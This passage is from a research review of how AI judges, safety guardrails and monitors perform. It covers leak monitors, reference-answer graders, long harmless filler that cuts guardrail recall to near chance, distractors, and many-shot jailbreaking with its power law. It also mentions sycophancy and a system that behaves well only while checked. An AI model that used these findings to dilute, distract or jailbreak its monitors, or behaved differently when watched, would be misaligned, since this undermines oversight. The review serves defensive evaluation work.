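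They then changed the policy. One version classified every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classified even neutral information on a sensitive topic as unsafe, so a request for self-harm support resources would count as a violation. On the multilingual prompts, following the new policies would have meant changing more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%.

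Most judges could follow an unfamiliar rule that was unrelated to what they had learned about safety. When the policy said that only ball sports were unsafe, most scored above 95% on a set of texts about sport and other harmless subjects, but two of the three judges built for safety work did much worse. Most judges also followed the policy by labeling dangerous prompts "safe", though the Claude models and a few others got at least 15% of those prompts wrong.

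Alloula and colleagues also relabeled the verdicts, asking for "category 1" or "category 2" instead of "unsafe" or "safe" while keeping the same definitions. The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to a new policy. Accuracy usually rose too, but responding more to the policy didn't guarantee applying it correctly. On the multilingual prompts, balanced accuracy under the policy about self-harm and sexual content rose from 57.5% to 68.1%. But when the judges assessed prompts together with replies under the stricter policy, it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%.

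In the deletion case, a written rule against deleting unnamed files may have little effect if the judge would have flagged the deletion anyway. The judge is more likely to disregard an unusual rule, such as permission to delete anything in a particular folder. The same tendency might protect it from text from a stranger that is presented as a new policy, but these experiments didn't test this.

### Evidence, and a rule for using it

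Xu tested missing evidence and missing instructions separately. The tests used the leak cases in which the session alone doesn't show whose address the assistant stated, so a monitor that sees only the session can't do better than 50%.

As evidence, Xu then gave monitors either a second run of the same request, with only the other customer's data changed, or the customer's true address on file. Some monitors also received a rule to compare the values and block if they differed. Another group had no second run and had to imagine one before applying the rule.

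| What the monitor had | No rule | With the comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| The session alone | 50.5% | 50.4%, with an imagined second run |
| The session and a real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The session and the true value on file | 68.2% | 100% |

Each score is balanced accuracy averaged over nine models, or six in the bottom row. Imagining the second run didn't help the monitors because they usually repeated the value they had already seen. Their guesses matched the real second run 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick from the four possible values.

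The low scores without a rule are more surprising. One model scored 49% even when given the true value, perhaps partly because the monitors under the basic instructions had to judge only whether the session was safe to release. A monitor could reasonably have taken a wrong address for an ordinary mistake, whereas the rule defined any difference as a leak. The monitors also had to give their verdict in at most 40 tokens. With more tokens for reasoning, a model might have compared the values without being told to.

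Xu originally reported a score of 90% for monitors with the true value and no rule. But Xu had written the pairs of values by hand, and in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be ranked, the other customer's value was the larger, later or higher-tier one. A monitor could therefore score well without using the file, by treating large values as suspect. Two leading language models had checked all 40 kinds of data and found nothing wrong. When Xu assigned the values at random, the score dropped to 68.2%.

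A single instruction raised the monitors' scores on an easier test, in which the leaked value was plainly of the wrong kind, as when the assistant gives the delivery address as "O+", a blood type. A 20-line program reached the ceiling on this test, but nine models averaged 60.9% and the best reached only 70%. Xu then told the monitors to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field and to block if it wasn't. Among the seven models that took both versions, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. With the same instruction, they stayed at about 50% on cases where the session held no clue, so the gain came from better use of the evidence.

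This result is hard to reconcile with the judges whose verdicts barely changed under a new safety policy, unless the two kinds of instruction work differently. Xu's rule defined what a piece of evidence meant, in a task where the monitor probably had no strong default, whereas the changed safety policies required judges to reverse verdicts that their training had reinforced.

A specific instruction also covers only the failures its author thought of. When a leak could also appear in a passing detail, monitors that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks in the detail. When Xu told the monitors to block on any difference between the two runs, they caught 90.4% of leaks in the passing detail but also flagged 75.7% of harmless sessions. GPT-4o applied the broad instruction less literally, which kept its false alarms to 6%, but it caught only 40%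 of leaks in the passing detail.

Adding more runs of the same request is safer, provided the monitor compares the right part of the replies. Suppose each run leaks another customer's address, picked at random from four. With two runs, the addresses match a quarter of the time and the leak goes undetected, so even a perfect monitor catches only 75% of leaks, for a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. The real monitors' balanced accuracy was 88.4% with two runs, 99.3% with four and 99.8% with eight, even though the wording of the replies varied between runs.

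Xu tested the monitors on cases where evidence was missing and the only correct answer was that they couldn't verify the session. The monitors had that option but chose it only 12.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of harmless sessions. A designer therefore can't rely on such a judge to report that it needs more information.

A second run has good provenance because the operator's own software produces it, but it can still be manipulated. Xu points out that a system able to recognise the check could behave well while the check lasts. It is also unknown whether a hostile customer could plant text that distracts the monitor from the comparison.

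### Other tasks and longer sessions

Xu repeated the experiment on traces from a real bug in the software that serves language models. Monitors scored about 50% when given a single session and just over 90% when also given a second run and the rule, which is close to the earlier results.

The results were less stable when the monitors had to detect sycophancy, an assistant's habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. If the user happens to be right, an honest assistant and a sycophantic one give the same answer. Running the exchange again with the user taking the opposite view distinguishes them. With both runs and the rule, the monitors averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini, which had scored in the high nineties on leaks, scored 50% on sycophancy. GPT-4o fell from 99% to 89% when Xu added the rule.

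An operator can't assume that a procedure that works for one kind of harm will work for another, even with the same judge. GPT-4o's result also shows that a correct instruction can make a judge perform worse if it already performed adequately without it.

To test the effect of session length, Xu placed the stated value in the middle of a session, surrounded by 2 to 64 turns of tool calls and results unrelated to the leak. Monitors given only the session stayed between 49.6% and 50.3%, as the total-variation bound requires. When monitors also had the second run and the rule, five of seven models held steady or improved by up to 9 points as the session grew. Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 72B were nearly perfect on short sessions but lost up to 39 points on longer ones, leaving them barely better than guessing.

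The smooth decline in the average over all seven models is misleading, since no single model declined smoothly. Length also seems to have lowered the average more when monitors lacked a rule. Between single exchanges and sessions of 16 turns, the average with a second run fell from 65.8% to 55.9% without the rule, but only from 90.0% to 86.3% with it.

The models in these tests, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4 (all from 2024 or 2025), are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models may well compare two addresses without a rule and handle 64 turns better, but the 50% ceiling would still apply to them.

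### Judging an answer against its sources

Comparing two addresses takes almost no reading, but a judge that checks a summary or a researched answer has to find the relevant passages in the source and decide whether they support the claims.

*Does Context Matter?* (Austin Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tests this skill with ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of answers with their source texts. The judge must pick the better answer by applying criteria in a fixed order. It first checks whether an answer rightly declines when the source lacks the information. If both answers make a real attempt, it prefers the one that is faithful to the source, then the more complete one, then the more concise one. Every judge sees each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and gets credit only if it is right both times, so guessing scores 25%.

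OpenAI's o1 came first among 20 judges with 55.3%. Its results varied greatly between tasks:

| What separates the two answers | o1's score |
|---|---|
| One wrongly declines to answer | 96.0% |
| One rightly declines to answer | 48.4% |
| Faithfulness, in answers to questions | 84.4% |
| Faithfulness, in summaries | 59.2% |
| Completeness, in answers to questions | 48.4% |
| Completeness, in summaries | 63.7% |
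| Conciseness, in answers to questions | 15.3% |
| Conciseness, in summaries | 27.0% |

A score of 15.3% is worse than guessing and probably comes from a preference for longer answers. Without the two conciseness tests, o1 would average about 67%. The two results on declining to answer are more relevant to whether evidence helps a judge. When the source contained the information, o1 nearly always judged correctly that declining was wrong. When the source did not contain it, o1 picked the invented answer in at least one of the two orders about half the time, so having the full source did not reliably help it detect missing information.

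ContextualJudgeBench always gives judges the source, so it measures how well they use the context but not how much the context helps. Accuracy generally fell as sources grew longer, up to about 11,000 tokens, but the tasks also changed with length. For instance, summarization tasks had longer sources than most question-answering tasks. The decline could therefore reflect harder material as much as length.

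Xu and colleagues also checked the explanations that six of the judges gave for correct verdicts, using GPT-4o to identify the criterion each explanation relied on. Counting only verdicts with the right criterion lowered the scores by about 20 points on average. Naming the relevant criterion in advance helped only a little, mostly on conciseness and on cases where declining was correct. Monitors benefited much more from being told to compare two addresses, whereas a judge told to look for unsupported claims still has to find them.

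Training for the task can help more. Coman (2025) trained RAGferee, a 24-billion-parameter judge, on about 4,000 pairs of answers and reports that it did significantly better on ContextualJudgeBench than o1 and a 70-billion-parameter judge trained on 680,000 pairs. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, tested 14 open-weight models on part of the same benchmark and found them only slightly better than chance. They scored each model by which answer it gave the higher probability, a method that tended to favour short answers. Chance was therefore 50%, and their figures aren't comparable with o1's.

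Franzone and colleagues then trained several of the models on pairs of answers where the source supports the better one. The largest gain on ContextualJudgeBench was in recognising when a model should decline to answer. They also built a similar legal test, in which the passage that settles a question is either mixed with nine irrelevant ones or missing. Their best training mix raised accuracy on this test by up to 25.6 points. Models trained mainly on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, also improved by up to 16.2 points on a test about American housing law, which suggests that using a source is partly a general skill, separate from knowing the subject.

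*LRBench and Judge-R1* (2026) reports that leading AI judges still struggle to find subtle reasoning errors in long medical, legal and academic texts. A judge trained to search the material over several turns consistently did better than judges that had to answer in a single turn.

### Reference answers

A reference answer removes much of this work, because the grader has to judge whether two answers agree instead of what is true. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) reports that GPT-5 was 96.1% accurate on a standard test of this kind and 90.5% on a harder one, compared with 93.2% and 72.6% for GPT-4o. These tests always supply the reference, so they don't measure how much it contributes to accuracy.

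Even a correct reference can mislead a judge, as the experiment with news summaries showed. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examines graders whose references list only some of the good answers. Across 624 answers, a grader that gave right or wrong verdicts wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references had gaps. Human annotators identified 26 factually correct answers that were missing from the references. Graders with only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 for graders with facts retrieved from elsewhere. A grader may therefore need another source before rejecting an answer that doesn't match the reference, though a match is good evidence that the answer is right.

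Graders respond very differently to a wrong reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took questions from four collections and replaced the correct reference with a false one. For a question whose answer is the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the false reference might be Jens Lehmann (another goalkeeper) or a random person who never played football. The grader's job was to mark an answer correct if it matched the reference, even when the reference was false.

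GPT-4o graded answers to a set of science questions correctly 98.5% of the time with the original references, but only 49.8% of the time with random false ones. It mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the reference exactly. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model's own knowledge. When they chose a false reference that matched an error in the grader's own knowledge, accuracy hardly fell. The problem was worse when the reference named a famous person, and milder on questions about facts that change quickly, where a model has less basis for confidence.

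The paper tests 13 graders and concludes that using a larger model doesn't fix the problem, but some newer reasoning models did much better. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every collection. Qwen3 30B lost 49.3 points on the science questions, while a version trained to reason before answering lost 13.8.

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step worked less well than that training. On the science questions with random false references, it increased the loss from 48.7 to 66.2 points, apparently by giving the model more opportunity to rely on its prior knowledge, but it reduced the loss when the false reference was plausible. A firmer instruction to follow the reference cut the 48.7-point loss to 34.1 points.

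Graded examples had little effect. They narrowed the loss slightly on three of the four collections with random false references, and widened it on all four with plausible false ones. This makes sense if GPT-4o could already compare an answer with a reference, since the examples demonstrated only that skill and did not resolve the conflict between the reference and what the model had learned in training.

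This test counts it as an error when a grader overrides the reference. That makes sense for a company whose reference is more up to date than the grader's training. But if someone with a stake in the result has altered the reference, overriding it could stop a false answer from getting full marks. GPT-5 followed the instructions far better than GPT-4o, and its accuracy by this measure stayed at or above 95% when the references were false. Someone who could edit its references would therefore have almost complete control over which answers it marked correct.

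## Experiments that add harmless filler

Harmless filler, such as the fifty pages of test logs in the deletion case, gives a judge more to read without changing the evidence or the right verdict.

In these experiments, researchers surround an item that has a known label with irrelevant text and vary the amount of text. In long inputs, small guardrails miss most of the harmful items they would catch in short ones. Larger general-purpose judges do better, at least at moderate lengths. Text that competes with the evidence seems to hurt them more than text that only adds length.

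### Fifteen guardrails in long inputs

*LongGuard* starts from about 15,000 prompts and replies that earlier safety benchmarks had labeled "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers surrounded each one with passages from English Wikipedia, for a total of 256 to 32,768 words. They had first run the passages through a set of guardrails and dropped any that even one guardrail flagged, so the filler should have given no reason for an "unsafe" verdict.

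They tested 13 guardrails with 4 to 20 billion parameters. Two have both a strict and a loose setting, which makes 15 configurations. Between the shortest and longest inputs, average unsafe recall (the share of harmful items that a judge flags) fell by 50 points, while average recall on safe items rose by only 1.3 points. Average balanced accuracy therefore dropped from about 80% to about 55%, which is close to guessing.

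The averages hide large differences between guardrails:

| Guardrail | Harmful items caught, 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words | Safe items passed, 256 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard (20B) | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 67.2% | 77.8% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 83.0% | 70.1% | 32.4% | 89.4% | 94.6% |
| LlamaGuard 4 (12B) | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 92.6% | 98.6% |
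| WildGuard (7B) | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 56.9% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 100.0% |

Results on short inputs are a poor guide to results on long ones. WildGuard caught slightly more harmful items than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard at 256 words but fell 69 points behind it on the longest inputs. Nearly 40% of WildGuard's outputs at that length weren't valid verdicts, and *LongGuard* counts those as errors, which explains part of the drop. ShieldGemma always gave a valid verdict, but it was "safe" every time.

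In 11 of the 15 configurations, recall on safe items rose with length. An operator who tracked only false alarms would think those guardrails were improving while they missed more and more harmful text.

Filler other than Wikipedia text also lowered unsafe recall. When the researchers repeated the test on six of the guardrails, recall fell by 41 points with real chat logs, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese text.

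### Dilution and length

In *LongGuard*'s control set, copies of the harmful text fill the whole input, so the input gets longer without diluting the harmful text. Between 256 and 32,768 words, unsafe recall fell from 76.0% to 25.1% with harmless filler and from 85.4% to 67.5% with copies.

Taken at face value, this means length accounts for about 18 points of the 51-point drop and dilution for the other 33. The split is rough because copying the harmful passage prevents dilution but also gives the guardrail many chances to detect the same evidence, which may be why recall was already 9 points higher at 256 words. The control set also contains no safe items, so it can't show whether the guardrails simply became more likely to flag any long, repetitive text.

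Even so, an 18-point drop is surprising when the entire input is harmful. *LongGuard* suggests the drop reflects limits on how much text the models can handle. The longest inputs are roughly 44,000 tokens, and developers train and test guardrails almost entirely on short text.

The guardrails also caught less harmful content when the harmful passage made up a smaller share of the input. They caught 73.7% of harmful prompts and 83.5% of harmful replies when the passage made up at least half of the words, but 31.7% and 33.6% when it made up less than 0.5%.

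### From attention to the verdict

According to the softmax calculation, filler should take attention away from the harmful passage. *LongGuard* tests this in six guardrails by measuring attention at the last input token, just before the verdict. From the shortest to the longest inputs, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. This drop is much smaller than the 128-fold growth in input length would suggest, so the guardrails still attended selectively to the passage to some extent.

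Before a guardrail answers, it gives each possible verdict an internal score, called a logit. The difference between the scores is the margin:

$$\text{margin} = \ell(\text{unsafe}) - \ell(\text{safe})$$

A guardrail outputs "unsafe" when the margin is positive. On harmful items, adding filler lowered the average margin in all six guardrails, and in several of them it pushed the margin below zero on many items. Adding copies of the harmful text did not generally lower the margin.

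The margin helps explain why verdicts can change abruptly when attention declines gradually. If filler lowers every margin by 3 points, the judge still reaches the right verdict on an item that started at 4 but not on one that started at 2.

*LongGuard* then compares 48 combinations of guardrail and length. With the effect of length removed, attention to the harmful passage correlated with the margin at 0.65, and the margin correlated with unsafe recall at 0.83. These results are consistent with attention affecting the margin, which in turn affects the verdict, but correlations can't rule out another cause that affects all three.

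Two interventions give more direct evidence. On inputs of about 8,000 to 33,000 words, the researchers hid everything except the harmful passage and the guardrail's own template, and unsafe recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they left an equal amount of filler visible instead of the harmful passage, recall fell to 24.0%, so the gain came from keeping the harmful passage visible, not from shortening the input. It is odd that the guardrails still flagged 24.0% of the inputs when they could no longer see anything harmful. Either they flag some inputs for reasons unrelated to the harmful passage, or hiding text disturbs them in some way.

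The other intervention left the whole input visible and increased attention to the harmful passage in the 5% of attention heads that most consistently picked it out. Multiplying that attention by eight raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Too little attention to the passage in those heads is therefore one cause of the missed verdicts, but increasing it raised recall much less than hiding the filler did.

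### Larger judges

General-purpose models also lose some accuracy when harmless text surrounds what they are looking for. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) kept the number of harmful sentences fixed, added harmless ones, and asked models to pick out the harmful sentences. Both recall and precision fell as the amount of harmless text grew.

The losses from filler can be small. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, a judge looking for errors in researched answers found 92.3% of them when it had the right source. Mixing that source with two to ten irrelevant documents lowered the detection rate by 2 to 5 points. Cutting the source down to the sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text, lowered the rate from 92.7% to 90.8% and slightly increased false alarms.

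Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested more recent judges on LongRewardBench, which tests judges on long inputs. Kev-4B, the smallest judge in this table, is a "decision model" that returns probabilities without writing any text.

| Judge | About 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 84.7% | 77.1% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 79.7% | 64.6% | 73.2% |
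| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9% | 75.0% | 58.5% |
| Kev-4B | 78.0% | 56.2% | 56.1% |

GPT-5.6 stayed roughly level, while Kev-4B lost about 22 points. But this isn't a controlled test of filler, because the longer inputs contain different and possibly harder questions. Each figure is also based on only 41 to 59 items, so it could easily be off by 10 points or more.

The effect of length depends on which questions the judges are given. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four strong judges on six datasets and did not find that longer texts are generally harder to judge. Accuracy mostly declined with length on three datasets, but on one it peaked at moderate lengths.

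Even frontier models used as monitors miss more harmful actions when transcripts get very long. *Paranoid Monitors* reports that standard monitors rated harmless records as more suspicious than malicious ones once the records exceeded 30,000 tokens.

### Agents that should refuse

An AI agent also makes a kind of safety judgment when it decides whether to carry out a harmful request. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded the inputs of four agents with up to 200,000 tokens and measured how often they refused harmful tasks.

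GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, GPT-5's stayed high, and Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%. The paper is inconsistent about how far Grok 4 Fast's rate fell. In the abstract, it is about 10% with 200,000 tokens of padding, but in the results section it is half its original level, which would be about 40%.

These were agents, not judges, and the padding also made them worse at ordinary work. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. A judge has no task to carry out, so the same padding might affect its verdicts differently.

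*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) suggests that an agent's decline over a long task has more to do with the number of dependent steps than with the amount of text. Padding lowered success, but each doubling of steps reduced success at about the same rate as in ordinary runs. Compressing the context made the decline steeper.

### When length does little harm

Filler badly degraded several guardrails, but it can be almost harmless to a much smaller model on a different task. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long input and asked for the river's code. A model with 1.5 billion parameters answered correctly at least 96% of the time, even with up to 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence around the statement.

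This contradicts an influential argument that length is harmful by itself. Earlier experimenters had hidden the filler from a model's attention while leaving the evidence at its original distance from the question, and accuracy still fell. Liu also found that hiding the filler cut accuracy, to about 52% at 32,000 tokens, but leaving the same filler visible did not reduce accuracy. Liu attributes the drop to the long gaps that hidden filler leaves between positions, which models never encounter in training. If *LongGuard*'s test of hiding the filler left similar gaps, its figure of 70.2% may understate how well guardrails can recognise the harmful passage.

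Length may still matter for other tasks. On general-knowledge exam questions, 4,096 tokens of neutral text lowered the same model's accuracy only from 59.1% to 57.5%, but the same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%.

One plausible reason filler is so much worse for guardrails is that Liu's question specifies exactly what to find, whereas a guardrail has to detect anything unsafe, however it is worded. Xu's monitors fit this explanation, since most coped with 64 turns of unrelated tool calls when they had a rule that specified which values to compare. Guardrails' training on short text is probably another reason. No experiment here varies the precision of the question while keeping the judge and the filler fixed, so the first explanation is still a guess.

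Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, removed filler instead of adding it. Models answered questions about simple facts hidden in the text of old books. Cutting the input to a quarter of its length while keeping every fact raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 19.6% to 27.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 32.5% to 42.9%. It made no significant difference to Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which already scored about 73% and 93% with the full input.

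Blindly cutting the middle of the input lowered GPT-5.5's score from 92.1% to 30.8%, because the cut usually removed the facts along with the filler. Trimming a judge's input could therefore do much more harm than leaving the filler in when the designer can't tell in advance which text matters.

Some newer models also tolerate very long inputs. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning about networks of facts, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at every length from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, a drop that could be due to chance. Neither model was close to perfect even at the shortest length, so the difficulty of the task may have lowered their scores more than the filler did.

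### Text that resembles the evidence

A distractor is added text that looks relevant but should not affect the verdict. Liu also filled the input with distractors written in the same form as the evidence, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Across five small models, the share of attention left on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much accuracy the model lost, while input length explained at most 8%.

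Most of the drop in accuracy came from statements that gave the river a different code. These are really contradictions rather than distractors. If one statement gives the code as 4821 and another gives it as 7350, even a perfect reader would have to guess, because the input gives no way to tell which is right. Some of the shorter inputs contained no such contradiction, and accuracy on those was at least 97%. Statements about the codes of other things made almost no difference.

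*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) has the same problem. Adding a sentence identical to the evidence except for its number cut accuracy by about a third, and adding two cut it by about two thirds. Guessing among the conflicting numbers would cut accuracy by half with one added sentence and by two thirds with two. Adding sentences that used a different label, such as "backup code", did not reduce accuracy.

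Distractors that don't contradict the evidence can still lower accuracy when the task gives the model less help in identifying the relevant material. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) placed a problem among others and varied how closely the others resembled it. Similar problems lowered accuracy in maths and especially in analogies, where each one suggested another possible rule. They did not lower accuracy when the question named the people or things in the problem the model had to solve.

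The arrangement of the text also mattered. When Gupta and colleagues mixed the steps of a maths problem with steps from the other problems, average accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1%, although the input contained the same sentences. A judge reading a long session may face a similar difficulty, because the actions it needs to connect can be far apart.

Related documents that lack the answer can also mislead a model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new language model, reports that such documents lowered scores on factual questions by 30% to 40% of their original value. Training on examples with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%.

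Irrelevant text can do harm even when it is short. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) tested irrelevant openings of up to 300 tokens and found that the drop in the right answer's score levelled off at about 50 tokens. If this holds for judges, one misleading paragraph could do as much harm as several.

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, found that irrelevant text reduced accuracy much more on questions that require combining facts than on questions with the answer in a single passage. As they added passages from unrelated questions, growing the input from 256 to 2,048 tokens, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 30.5% on questions that require combining facts, and from 63.5% to 57.0% on single-passage questions. However, they preserved only a short extract containing the answer, so some of the other facts a question needed may have been missing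 even in the shortest inputs. If so, the model may have been guessing, which would make it easier to mislead.

There is less evidence about judges, and it is mixed. Alloula and colleagues found that an irrelevant explanation hardly affected most safety judges. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a source document from a different question, similar in length and kind to the right one. The judge raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer with no source, 20.9 with the wrong source and 7.5 with the right one. Because the wrong document appeared to be the answer's source, the judge treated mismatches between the two as errors.

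In *LongGuard*, filler on the same topic as the harmful passage did slightly less damage than random filler, with unsafe recall 2 to 4 points higher depending on length. The researchers suggest that a related topic keeps the guardrail sensitive to risk. But recall would also be higher if the guardrail simply flagged more of everything on a sensitive topic, so the gain may have come with more false alarms.

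### Whether reasoning helps

A model that reasons before it answers may set distractors aside, but it may also use them in its reasoning. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models on 11 datasets with random documents, random chat logs, or misleading text written for each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 without distractors to 70.8 with random documents and 48.0 with the misleading text. The average for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 72.0 to 61.1 and 50.2 under the same conditions.

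These averages are harmonic means, so a single bad result lowers them sharply. The paper's most striking figure, a drop of about 80%, is relative to the original score and comes from a small model with 8 billion parameters.

The paper also claims that random text is enough to make models misbehave. Its main example is that Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a social bias test fell from 94.0% to 60.5%, but the results table shows that the misleading text caused that fall. With random documents, the score was 90.0%.

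When distractors were present, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. Lee, Jo and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning gives a model more opportunity to misinterpret the distractors. But models may also reason for longer about questions they find hard, which would produce the same pattern even if the extra reasoning did not cause the errors.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tests whether models can follow a four-step deduction while ignoring irrelevant rules, and finds no consistent advantage for reasoning models. Two reasoning models, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3.5 9B, and two ordinary models, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 3 27B, made no mistakes with up to 128 irrelevant rules. Some larger reasoning models did worse.

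Filler can also hurt judges that reason. In *LongGuard*, two guardrails that explain their verdicts, GuardReasoner and NemotronReasoning, lost 44 and 63 points of unsafe recall. In Subramanian's tests, reasoning raised GPT-5.6's accuracy from 84.4% to 93.1% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons between two answers, but only from 81.3% to 82.7% on the long inputs of LongRewardBench.

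## Experiments that add repeated examples or earlier verdicts

Unlike filler, which only adds length, a run of similar examples gives a judge a pattern to copy, even if none of them is relevant to the current case. In the deletion case, the judge has already given eleven "allow" verdicts when the command to delete `old_results` arrives.

Hundreds of examples can lead a language model to give replies that its training was meant to prevent, and more examples generally make such replies more likely. Earlier verdicts also affect a judge's later ones, but in a test of 12 models the changes looked little like copying and hardly grew after the first five verdicts.

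### How examples can outweigh training

In-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the input, can work against a model's training. Safety training adjusts the model's parameters so that it tends to refuse harmful requests, but enough examples of a conflicting pattern can override that tendency. Agarwal (2024) reports in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* that large numbers of harmless examples can override biases from a model's original training. They work about as well as fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the parameters.

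Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, argue that the examples act like temporary fine-tuning. They gave two small models the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples of compliance, and recorded each model's internal state each time. With one example, the state was close to those that harmful requests normally produce. It moved a little further away with each increase, and with 16 examples it was among the states that harmless requests produce. This is a reason to expect the effect of the examples to grow with their number.

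Their theory explains the dose less well than their measurements show it. Let $u_i$ be the change in internal state that a step of fine-tuning on example $i$ would cause. They approximate the effect of $N$ examples in the input as

$$\Delta Z \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i,$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The right side is an average, so sixteen similar examples should have about the same effect as one unless $\eta$ grows with $N$. The formula gives the direction of the change but doesn't explain why more examples have a larger effect.

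### The many-shot power law

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested a much wider range of example counts. The researchers gave five models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.0, up to 256 examples of unwanted behaviour. The table shows the share of Claude 2.0's replies that were harmful, for four kinds of request.

| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
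|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

A test with eight examples would have suggested that the model was safe. To detect changes too small to show up in such rates, Anil and colleagues also measured the probability that a model assigned to a particular harmful reply. They found that it followed a power law:

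$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n \text{ examples})] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side is the average negative log-probability of the harmful reply. It is large when the reply is unlikely and zero when the reply is certain. $C$ sets the starting level, and a higher $C$ means the model is safer with few examples. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast this protection weakens as $n$ grows. $K$ is the level that remains however many examples are added, so if $K$ is above zero, the reply never becomes certain.

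To illustrate with invented constants, suppose the harmful reply is a single word, $K$ is 0, $C = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Sixteen examples then give $8/\sqrt{16} = 2$, so the probability of the reply is $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%. The other columns show what happens if safety training doubles $C$ or halves $\alpha$.

| Examples | $C=8$, $\alpha=0.5$ | $C=16$, $\alpha=0.5$ | $C=8$, $\alpha=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
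| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 256 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 4,096 | 88.2% | 77.9% | 36.8% |

Doubling $C$ makes the model far safer with one example, but an attacker can cancel the gain by using four times as many examples. Halving $\alpha$ makes no difference with one example, but the attacker then has to square the number of examples, from 16 to 256, to reach the same 13.5%. Anil and colleagues found that safety training mostly raised $C$ and left $\alpha$ about the same, even when they trained a model specifically to resist this attack. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, describes the result as a delay, because the model still gave harmful replies after more examples.

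Two other findings link the attack to ordinary in-context learning. Performance on six harmless question sets, on subjects such as logic and trivia, also followed power laws as Anil and colleagues added examples. Within one model family, larger models had larger exponents, as one would expect if they learn better from examples. If the attack does rely on in-context learning, it could be hard to remove the weakness without also making a model worse at following the examples that a judge's designer supplies.

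A power law is also slower than the mixture theory of Wolf and colleagues suggests. In that theory, each new sentence from the bad source multiplies the odds that the text comes from that source by a roughly constant factor, so once the bad source dominates, the probability of any other source should shrink exponentially. Real models seem to be less efficient than the theory predicts.

Anil and colleagues offer a toy model of why the effect builds up gradually. One attention head averages the information from all the examples and passes the average on to the rest of the model. With few examples the average is noisy, and with many it settles close to the pattern they share. If $p_n$ is the chance of a harmful reply after $n$ examples, the calculation gives roughly

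$$p_n \approx p_\infty - \frac{c}{n}.$$

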